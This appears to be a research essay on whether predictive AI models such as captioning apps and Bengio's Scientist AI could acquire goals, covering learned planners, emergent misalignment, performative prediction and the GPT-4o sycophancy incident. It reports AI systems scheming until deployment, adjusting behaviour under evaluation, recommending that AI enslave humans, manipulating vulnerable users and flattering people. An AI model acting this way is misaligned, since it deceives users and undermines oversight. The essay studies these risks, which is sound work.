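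A commenter on the post had given a more mechanical reply. A model that distorts an answer now to make later ones easier gets the present answer wrong, and training pushes against the error. Suppose a model reports 0.46 instead of a true 0.30 whenever it classifies a question as coming from real use. Each such report adds about 0.054 to the expected loss on that question. If the model wrongly classifies one training example in 100 as real use, its average loss over all the examples rises by about 0.0005, so training pushes weakly but steadily against the distortion.

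The post's author answered that a sufficiently capable model would behave well until deployment, so the training loss would not penalize it. The commenter replied that the loss also doesn't rule out a model that crashes on deployment or displays a picture of a paperclip, so it gives no reason to expect a schemer in particular. A model would also have to scheme imperfectly before it could scheme perfectly, and training would correct the imperfect scheming.

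This seems a good reason to doubt that scheming would develop gradually, provided that models often confuse training with use. An experiment listed on LawZero's research page makes such confusion less certain. The researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion weights while the models read a particular sentence. They either masked some of the activity, as dropout does during training, or added random noise. The models could identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to tell masking from noise. The researchers discuss whether such signals could let a model recognise training. The experiment did not test whether a model would act on that knowledge, and none of these models was a Scientist AI.

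### Unspoken knowledge and approximate answers

"Eliciting latent knowledge" is the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally. Even a model that answers accurately might represent something important that its answers leave out. In the Scientist AI, the Explainer must state its reasons in words, the Predictor assigns each reason a probability, and training penalises reasons that do not support the conclusion.

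Bengio says this is not a complete solution. The Predictor might fail to report some things it could deduce, but he argues that, with enough data and computation, its confident answers can be trusted. A guardrail can treat uncertainty as a reason to stop. He also cannot rule out that the meaning of a statement such as "the road is clear" would drift inside the model. He suggests testing for this by comparing how the Predictor and an ordinary language model use statements.

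A hidden process in the weights could still give sensible explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would either show up in the explanations or need a large set of coordinated errors, which their theorem makes improbable. This reply depends on C_bad and R_shell, so it reassures only readers who already believe that the product of the two is small.

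A further objection is that nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, since it covers more statements than any computer could list. The reply is that approximation produces errors and uncertainty but does not create a reward for steering the world, and that designers can use wider safety margins. This is a fair answer about motives, but it leaves open how large the errors would be and whether even the exact posterior would account for a given hazard. The theorem measures harm by the posterior's estimates, not by what would actually happen. If the records contained nothing about near-silent electric buses, the Predictor and the posterior might both overlook them, and the Predictor could still count as safe under the theorem.

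*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* raises a related problem about an earlier harm bound, which Bengio and other collaborators published in 2025. That bound holds only if the true theory of the world is among the system's hypotheses. Confirming this would require checking that the system models the world well enough, which is much of what a safety guarantee was supposed to establish. The 2026 design also requires a correct model among its hypotheses. This is more plausible than before because the hypotheses can be computer programs of any length, but it is no easier to check.

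### What the bound excludes

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, calls the result "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". The result concerns only hidden goals in the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse by people, honest mistakes due to too little data or computation, questions designed to trick the system, data or priors engineered to cause harm, and groups of Predictors that interact.

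The bound also excludes agents built on the Predictor, and this may be its most important exclusion. In April 2026, Bengio told the podcast host Robert Wiblin how to build one. A program uses the Predictor to estimate the probability that each available action would both achieve the user's goal and satisfy a safety goal, then chooses an action based on those estimates. He believes that a modified form of training can give such an agent similar guarantees, but the 2026 theorem does not cover it. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* adds that no theorem about training can stop someone from attaching such a program.

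Someone could also build an agent by following the Predictor's advice. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 proposal, imagines asking how to cure cancer and receiving a list of steps that includes building an agent. The guardrail might withhold that answer if the designers had counted the result as a harm and the Predictor estimated the probability of that harm accurately. The post also argues that a system cannot learn what causes what without acting on the world. A commenter objected that human writing already contains a lot of reliable causal knowledge. That dispute is about how useful the Predictor would be, not whether it would have goals.

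### Evidence since publication

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test the bound. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starts, then look for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. In November 2026, LawZero's research page listed the experiment on disturbed activity but no test of the Predictor or the bound. In July, LawZero (2026) had announced that the chip company NVIDIA was donating computing resources to train and evaluate the core components.

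Wiblin reports that critics doubt the design would be so technically solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, while a model on the scale of the leading ones would cost billions. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, make the Predictor one layer of a larger system that also includes limits on an agent's permissions, independent verification and monitoring.

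### The conditions applied to a captioning app

Comparing the street app with the Scientist AI design shows which protections an ordinary product has and how it loses them, though the app was never meant to follow that design.

| Condition | Captioning model trained on recorded captions | Product decision that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The loss ignores the effects of outputs | Met | Rewarding captions that users rate highly |
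| Developers choose among versions using fixed data | Met if they use a stored test set | Releasing the version that keeps the most users |
| The data separate facts from claims | Not met, since training treats every caption as correct | Adding ordinary web text makes the problem larger |
| Training does not start from a pretrained language model | Met by small, older models | Building on a pretrained model to get better captions |
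| The model keeps no memory between questions | Usually met | Storing notes about each user's habits |
| Giving no answer is safe | Often not met at a road | Encouraging walkers to rely on warnings |

The choice among versions is easy to overlook because it happens after training has finished. Suppose a company tries 16 versions of the app on real walkers and keeps the one that the fewest people delete. This choice supplies at most four bits of information, far less than ordinary training does, but those bits come from the effects of the outputs. If hesitation annoys walkers, the company may keep the version that most readily outputs "road clear", even though walkers' reactions were never part of its training loss.

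Retraining on footage from users is a less obvious case. Bengio and colleagues allow a later training run to include records of what happened after deployment, as ordinary observations. A company that kept only footage of the walks users rated highly would not meet this condition, because what the next model learned would then depend on the outcomes.

The guardrail would need changes too. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that situations where withholding one is itself risky need a separate analysis. A pedestrian who is used to hearing warnings may take silence to mean that no car is coming. The app would have to tell the pedestrian when it could not judge the crossing, and its designers would have to estimate the risk of that message as well.

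The theorem does not apply to a narrow vision model like Mobilio's, which cannot answer questions about harm. But the simple four-step argument fits Mobilio's model very well, because it learned from a fixed set of photographs and had no persuasive writing to imitate. Developers who build an app on a pretrained language model can also satisfy the first two steps during fine-tuning if they train it only on recorded captions. But they start from a model that has already learned to imitate people with goals, and that other developers may have trained to win users' approval.

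## Whether a predictor could learn to plan on the inside

Training on recorded data does not reward a model for steering the world, but it could reward planning wherever planning helps the model match the data. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is itself a search of this kind, through possible weights. If training finds a network that also searches, that network is a "mesa-optimizer", or learned planner, whose objective nobody has programmed.

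The learned objective can differ from the training objective without anyone noticing. Suppose training rewards a program for reaching the door in mazes where every door is red. A planner that looks for doors and a planner that looks for red things would earn the same reward. In a new maze with a blue door and a red box, the planner that looks for red things would navigate competently to the box.

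Whether something is an optimizer depends on whether it carries out a search internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer did any searching. Hubinger and colleagues treat image classifiers the same way. Training searches for weights that give few errors, but the resulting network generally doesn't search for anything.

### When training would favour a planner

The main condition is variety. In a toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, training has P bits of optimisation to spend, where each bit halves the range of strategies still under consideration. Producing a network that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) bits. Training spreads the rest over N situations that each need their own strategy, so the total optimisation applied to each situation is

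(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 5x². With 10 situations, the best choice is x = 1, which raises the total only slightly, from 100 bits to 100.5. With 100 situations, the best choice is x = 10, which raises the total from 10 bits to 15. A network that searches can work out a strategy for the situation it faces, whereas training has to prepare for every situation in advance.

Training may also favour search because it tends to favour simple solutions, and a general method for solving mazes takes less space to write down than every turn in one very long maze. A large network has more room for a planner, and a network that can store intermediate results can run one for longer. Data produced by people may make a planner more likely to develop, because predicting someone who plans could require planning. But training improves a network in small steps, so it may never produce a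 complete planner unless a partial one is already useful.

The table applies these conditions to the systems discussed so far. The entries are judgements, since Hubinger and colleagues mention classifiers only briefly.

| Condition | Street classifier | Captioning model trained from scratch | Captioning model built on a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different situations need different strategies | Hardly, since the same visual features serve most pictures | Hardly | Yes, its text includes games, proofs and arguments |
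| The model can store intermediate results | No | Only in the words of a short caption | Yes, especially if it reasons in text before answering |
| The data require predicting people | Only how annotators label | Only how annotators describe | Yes |
| The network is large | Usually not | Usually not | Yes |

Recognising a half-hidden van takes context, but it doesn't require comparing possible futures. A classifier probably comes closest to needing that when its labels depend on what will happen next. For example, a model that rates the danger of a street scene might do better if it could predict whether a driver is about to turn, which means predicting what a person with a plan will do.

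### Look-ahead in a chess network

Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a learned planner. Chess later provided a good test, because researchers know what planning in chess looks like. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, combines a search that programmers wrote with a neural network that examines a position once and gives each legal move a probability. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network has 109 million weights and keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

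The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The knight move makes sense only if the player has foreseen the rook move.

They then used activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position that called for a different move. They copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how far the probability of the correct move fell. Patching the square where the third move would land, h4 in the example, lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88 in one middle layer, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the next most influential square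 lowered the log-odds by only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Blocking that connection, a single number out of about 1.5 million of its type, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. The patching shows that the network uses this information, since the probe alone would show only that it is present.

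The researchers chose puzzles that seemed to need look-ahead, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that it can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned habits can override the look-ahead, so even a network that plans may not follow its plan.

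This result matters for predictors because the network learned to look ahead by training to predict a planner's choices, the moves that the surrounding search selected. It looks ahead in a single pass, with no memory between moves, so a classifier's lack of memory would not by itself prevent look-ahead. However, looking ahead helps a network predict chess moves, and it would not help a classifier label a photograph of a van.

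### Planning a rhyme

A language model writes one token at a time, but it can plan the rhyme at the end of a line before starting the line. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word had also shaped the words leading up to it. In a sample of 25 poems, adding the features for an unrelated word at the line break made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. However, the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

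Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, objected that this evidence came from a few examples in one closed model, and tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's internal activity at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activity at a single token. After a first line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight". The researchers concluded that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with a billion weights.

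Two other studies used stricter tests and found less evidence of planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count an internal representation of a later word as a plan only if it causes the model to write both that word and a suitable lead-up to it. In their simplest test, the model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent the noun. Among the Qwen-3 models they tested, the one with 14 billion weights chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always chose "a". Switching off the features for the planned noun made correct answers less likely, and amplifying them fivefold corrected many failures.

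In the larger models, Hanna and Ameisen could change a couplet's final rhyme in about 40% of attempts. But the new words before the rhyme did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words did. The models seemed to represent the sound the line had to end on without choosing earlier words that led up to it.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found a similar gap. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could detect the coming rhyme at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched the activity there, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, in up to 63% of completions. The others, including a Llama model with 70 billion weights, kept relying on the last word of the first line.

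Part of the disagreement is about where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues used whichever position worked best in each model, which Ma and Rui say was usually the last word of the first line. Steering there may only change which word the model rhymes with. But Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and had each model finish its own second line again. The models returned to the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line already led towards it to some extent. The studies suggest that models of this size prepare a few words ahead when it helps and seldom plan a whole line. The distance also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found short horizons in text generated from a grammar and longer ones in models trained to find paths.

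Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why ordinary training produces so little planning. During training, the model receives the text's actual words so far, even where it would have chosen others. A model that would have written "a" before "accountant" still gets "an" before it has to predict the noun, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs removes this help and may increase the pressure to plan. The ability to plan also grew with model size, and the models studied are much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, which may plan further ahead.

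### What a captioning model might plan

No one seems to have published comparable tests of planning inside image classifiers or captioning models. The nearest work does not test for planning. *Quantifying the amount of visual information used by neural caption generators* (2018) found that such models depend less on the picture as the caption gets longer, though this dependence peaks at nouns. *Efficient Modeling of Future Context for Image Captioning* (2022) notes that a conventional captioning model has no access to later words while it writes, and proposes a way to give it information about them. Language models also lack access to later words, but they can still prepare for them.

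A captioning model probably does a little planning of this kind. If a photograph shows an ambulance, the model has to choose "an" before it writes the noun. Researchers could suppress its features for "ambulance" and check whether the article changes. In a good model it probably would, since the picture shows which noun is coming.

A street app that chooses "an" because "ambulance" comes next is planning its output. To plan over the world, it would have to choose "ambulance" because the walker will stop on hearing it. That would require it to represent the walker, predict how the walker would react to different sentences and prefer some reactions to others. Leela looks ahead to the consequences of its moves, but only to those on the board. The rhyme experiments found that a model can plan its words, but they did not test whether it plans how to affect readers.

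Planning over the output could still matter for safety. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model able to plan without writing its plan down could pursue a hidden goal without alerting monitors that read its text. But the model would need to have such a goal, and planning a rhyme is not evidence that it does.

### What a planner inside an imitator would know

Suppose training did produce a planner inside a predictor, with accuracy as its goal. Yudkowsky argued as early as 2008 that such a planner would see that control over humanity could help it succeed. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject this and five other arguments that a model trained to imitate people could cause human extinction. Their reply to Yudkowsky runs roughly as follows:

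1. A planner must have beliefs about what its choices cause.
2. If two accounts fit its past equally well and one is much simpler, it is unlikely to take the complex one seriously.
3. On a narrow account, its choices affect only the calculation that produces the current prediction. On a wide account, they control a computer on Earth and can affect everything around it.
4. Its choices have never had a visible effect outside the calculation before the calculation ended.
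5. The narrow account therefore fits everything in its past, and it is much simpler.
6. So the planner will not understand its choices as affecting the outside world.

A planner of this kind could hold a lot of information about streets and walkers. In a street app, it might choose which part of the picture to process next because it has learned that the lower left often helps to locate the kerb. But it would not connect its own choices to the walker. Training does not reward that connection, because what happens after a prediction doesn't affect the prediction's accuracy.

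The weakest premise is that the narrow account is much simpler than the wide one. A model that predicts people well already contains information about computers, including those that run AI, so the wide account might seem to add almost no complexity. Cohen and Hutter answer that this information isn't enough to predict what would happen if a planner chose differently. That also requires a rule connecting each possible choice to the state of one particular machine, and any such rule adds complexity.

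This reply establishes that the wide account requires something extra, but not that it requires a lot. A captioning model trained only on street photographs would have to invent the idea of a computer that runs it. A language model has read many descriptions of language models, how developers train them and what people do with their answers, so it may be missing little more than the fact that it is one. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when somebody is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, so some systems apparently connect their outputs with their circumstances. These systems may not be pure imitators, though. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all the leading language models as products of reinforcement learning that developers keep close to a purely predictive model.

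The argument also assumes that the planner cares only about the accuracy of the current prediction. A planner with some other goal could use the wide account. One worry is that such a planner would imitate people well during training to protect its weights, then pursue its own goal after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training it would only be approving the output of whichever part of the network does the imitating. A constant "yes" would work just as well, so training would tend to gradually remove the planner and reuse its weights. They say this argument isn't conclusive, partly because a network may use the same weights for planning and imitating.

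Their conclusion covers only what their title calls "existentially safe". They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a model that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human. But people do lie, flatter and pressure each other, so a model that did the same could be an excellent imitation.

### Imitating people who have goals

A model can therefore produce goal-directed text without containing a planner. For example, a model that predicts the next word of a complaint will do better if it represents what the writer wants, because that explains the flattery in the first paragraph and the deadline in the last. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people may require something similar to human judgement, including motives. Bengio and colleagues think that training on human writing plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation,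 and that rewarding it for answers people like makes the problem worse.

Cohen and Hutter discuss a related argument, also from Yudkowsky, that a model that can simulate a person's reasoning must contain a reasoner that could pursue its own goals. They reply that the simulated reasoning produces a plan from the options available to the simulated person, such as sending emails, and that nothing in the network carries out the plan.

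That seems right for plans that require a bank account or a pair of hands. The argument is weaker when the simulated person would act by speaking, because the model also produces words. Suppose a language model reads a transcript in which an anxious father guides his blind daughter along a street by phone. The road is empty, but he says "car coming" so that she will wait for him. A model that continues the transcript well might write the same warning. If she stopped reacting to those words, the father would try others, and a good imitation of him would too.

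While the model imitates the father, it meets the working definition of having a goal about the world roughly as well as it imitates him. The goal would disappear if the transcript had a different speaker, though the daughter would still be standing at the kerb. This makes it much less stable than a person's goals.

A captioning model trained from scratch also imitates people, but the people who wrote its captions were nearly always trying to describe a picture, so imitating them produces descriptions. Its data include mistakes and omissions, but hardly any examples of someone choosing words to make a listener stop. A captioning model built on a language model has learned from the full range of human writing. Training it on captions makes description its usual behaviour but doesn't necessarily remove other behaviours. When developers train only the connector between the image encoder and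 the language model, as Lee and colleagues did with GLM-5.2, they leave unchanged everything the language model learned about persuasion.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training can also change which of these behaviours a model shows. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) reported in *Nature* that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code changed its behaviour on matters unrelated to code, an effect they call emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humans.

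*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an earlier account of the work, describes a control in which the training examples gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security. With that reason included, the broad misalignment did not appear. A plausible explanation is that the model learned what kind of writer would produce each set of examples. Someone who secretly gives a user unsafe code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but a teacher who requests it for a lesson is not.

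Later experiments support this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in the internal activity of the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. These directions existed before fine-tuning and were shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful training. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced rates of up to 45.4%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

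The material for such a persona seems to come from ordinary text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compared features like these with a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Training on stories about villains may give a model the ability to sound like one, but the form of later examples seems to affect whether it does.

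The effect also occurs in models that accept images. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a language model with an image encoder, on 1,500 photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it about unrelated photographs, had another model score the answers for misalignment from 0 to 100, and kept the worst of three answers to each question. The average rose from 1.4 to 70.7. Everyday photographs often show people, so some of this rise may have been the same racism in a new setting. The model also scored 41.2 on questions without pictures, which is better evidence of a broad change. After mixing in 90% harmless examples, the score on the photographs was still about 39, but the paper prints the same figure for a different experiment, so one of the two may be an error.

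These scores are not evidence of a stable goal, because they measure what the answers contain and not whether a model would change its answers if their effects changed. A model that gives one misaligned answer in five is behaving more like an actor who slips in and out of a role than like a planner. Even so, a single misaligned answer from a street app could get someone killed at a crossing.

Emergent misalignment is a much smaller worry for a captioning model trained from scratch than for one built on a language model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes one street app of each kind on captions that leave out cyclists. The app trained from scratch would probably learn to leave out cyclists, and perhaps other small objects. The app built on a language model might learn only this omission, or it might also take on the role of a narrator who hides dangers and give bad advice about when to cross.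 The control with the security class suggests that this broader change would be less likely if the captions came with an innocent reason, such as an instruction to keep them short. Nobody seems to have run this comparison.

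## What happens when predictions change what they predict

The argument that training gives a predictor no goals assumed a fixed set of records that the model's outputs could not change. Many products break that assumption. A bank that estimates a high risk of default may charge the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performative predictions, which change the probability of the thing they predict. A forecast can also make itself false, as when a collision alarm prevents the collision by making the driver brake.

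Most captions hardly affect what they describe, because the camera has already recorded the car or empty road by the time the model writes its sentence. But "You are about to step off the kerb" is performative, meaning that it can change the outcome it predicts, because a walker who hears it will probably stop. An app's captions can also affect which pictures and labels its developers collect for the next version.

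### Forecasts that readers act on

A scoring rule gives a forecaster points based on the reported probability and what then happens. The rule is strictly proper if a forecaster always gets the highest expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. One such rule is the log score, ln q, where q is the probability given to the actual outcome. It is the training loss −ln q with the sign reversed. If the chance of a car is 0.30, a report of 0.30 has an expected score of −0.61 and a report of 0.50 has −0.69. But this guarantee assumes that the report does not influence the outcome.

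Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop that assumption. In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run then becomes

f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast is a fixed point if it is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that f(p) = p. This formula has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table adds two other forecasts for comparison.

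| Published forecast | Chance of a run after readers react | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5% | −0.30 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | −0.25 |

A forecaster that cared only about its score, and foresaw how readers would react, would rather forecast 10% or 90% than 60%, because predictable events earn better scores. It would be indifferent between 10% and 90%, although the bank would probably survive after the first forecast and probably fail after the second. It would do best by forecasting about 97%, which would make a run very likely but still overstate the risk.

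The exaggeration improves the expected score because a small departure from a fixed point barely reduces accuracy but still influences readers. Raising the forecast from 90% to 91% raises the chance of a run to 90.6%, and the expected score rises from −0.325 to −0.311. A fixed point can be the best report only if this influence doesn't raise the score, for example because readers ignore small changes in the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how reactions vary, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports of complete certainty.

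The direction of the distortion depends on how people react. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studied events whose probability moves towards the forecast. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and that chance moves a quarter of the way towards whatever the expert reports. Under a quadratic scoring rule, the expert does best by reporting 80%, and the chance becomes 72.5%. For other events, an extreme forecast moves the probability back towards even odds, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. The expert then does best by understating how likely the favourite is to win.

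For yes-or-no questions, designers who know a limit on how strongly people react to a prediction can choose a scoring rule that brings the report with the highest expected score as close to honesty as they like. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that any such rule must penalize the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, which would make it hard to use for training. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap between that report and an honest one arbitrarily small.

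### What retraining finds

A strategic forecaster would publish the 97% forecast. Ordinary training doesn't search for that forecast, because each update treats the recorded outcome as fixed and gives the model no credit for influencing it.

Suppose the newspaper publishes the same forecast for many similar banks, counts the runs and retrains its model to match. If the first forecast is 97%, runs occur at 94% of the banks, so the next forecast is 94%, and further retraining brings it down to 90%. Retraining removes the exaggeration that the scoring rule would have rewarded. A model that starts at 70% climbs to 90%, and so helps to bring about runs at nine in ten banks, while one that starts at 50% sinks to 10%. Where the forecasts end up depends only on where they start.

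Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has helped to produce returns the same model. They prove that retraining converges to such a model when the loss has a suitable shape and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. Suppose people always do the opposite of what a forecast suggests, so that the outcome is 0 after any forecast above one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest data then makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

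Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show how to avoid this problem. They consider learning methods whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, which include common forms of gradient descent and retraining. If a developer deploys a random mixture of the successive models that such a method produces, the mixture is nearly stable however people respond. In the contrary example, a model retrained on all the data so far would forecast 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching 0.5. On the data that a long run of these models produces, no single forecast would do noticeably better than the mixture.

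Researchers in this field usually want the best-scoring model. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats stable models mainly as a substitute that is easier to find and certify. But a stable model may be the better goal if the worry is AI systems that steer people, because the best-scoring model gets part of its score by changing the world.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence on outcomes even if nobody trains it to. The model might search among possible predictions for the one with the highest expected score, as a learned planner would. Developers or markets might select whole models by their results. A model trained only on historical data might behave differently once it knows it can influence outcomes. Or developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradient descent.

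### Experiments on selecting whole models

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested how selection affects very small systems. The paper calls an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve a model's performance but the training method doesn't lead the model to learn that behaviour. For example, a news recommender could predict clicks more accurately if its hard-to-predict readers left.

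In the simplest test, a model predicts two random numbers that are zero on average, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. The model can therefore make its next task easier by accepting a worse score now. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many models side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The loss function stayed the same. With large populations, the models often made the bad prediction, because the ones that had made their own tasks easier tended to survive. Frequent replacement made this more common. It sometimes happened even when replacement took place after every step, probably because a model that makes the bad prediction in one step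 tends to have made it in the previous step too, so its current task is already easier.

A second test shows that selection among models isn't the only cause. In each round, a learner could gain half a point by defecting, but this would cost it a full point in the next round. The researchers set it to value only the current reward, so it should always have defected. Yet Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, with no selection among models. It seldom changed its action, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too and avoided the penalty for defecting. This made cooperation appear to pay immediately. Training on immediate reward alone can therefore still reward longer-term effects by accident.

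The third experiment simulated a news service. The recommender was a small network that predicted which type of article each user would click on, and every article it put in the top position increased interest in that topic. Users also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training produced more accurate predictions than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Above 60% accuracy, it changed both more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy, but at low accuracies it changed them less, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive.

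The researchers also tried moving the models between copies of the environment, so that a model would not benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation. The drift came from the researchers' assumptions about users, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much real recommenders change people. It does show that a change in how developers select models can increase the drift without any change in the loss.

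A later paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), used reinforcement learning to train language models directly on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulation and deception that earned good feedback. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. An average over all users could easily miss this behaviour.

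### Three versions of the street app

If developers train the street app once on fixed photographs and captions, its effects on walkers never reach its weights.

A second version learns from its users. Suppose the company saves each caption as the correct label for its picture unless the user reports a mistake. It collects 1,000 pictures of half-hidden roads, 300 of which contain a car. Users report half of the false alarms, because they wait and no car comes, but only a tenth of the missed cars, because most of those cars pass at a safe distance.

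If the current model outputs "road clear" for all 1,000 pictures, users report 30 missed cars, and the saved labels show a car in 3% of the pictures. If it outputs "car" every time, users report 350 of the 700 false alarms, and the labels show a car in 65%. The next model learns a probability of 3% or 65%, although 30% of the pictures contain a car. If it outputs whichever answer is more probable, it and its successors will repeat the previous model's answer. This persistent error is a serious fault, but it is not evidence of steering, because the training doesn't reward any model for influencing users.

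In the third version, the company also chooses between models by how users respond. If it counts corrections, it will keep the model that always outputs "road clear", because that model receives 30 corrections and the other receives 350. But a missed car is far more dangerous than a false alarm. Star ratings can also mislead the company. Suppose 60 confident users give the app 4.5 stars and 40 cautious users give it 3, for an average of 3.9. A brisker model that drives away 30 of the cautious users will raise the average to about 4.3 without serving anyone better.

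A company that picked the best of 16 models every month for four years, each time starting from the last winner, would supply up to 192 bits of information about users' reactions, compared with four bits from a single choice. Repeated selection could therefore produce a much more complicated habit, especially if some of the variants affect how users walk or which users stay, and the engineers might never learn why the winning models won.

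### Flattery that users reward

Something like the third version has already happened with a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that the company rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

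Users' reactions influenced the update at two stages. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, it also gave the model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

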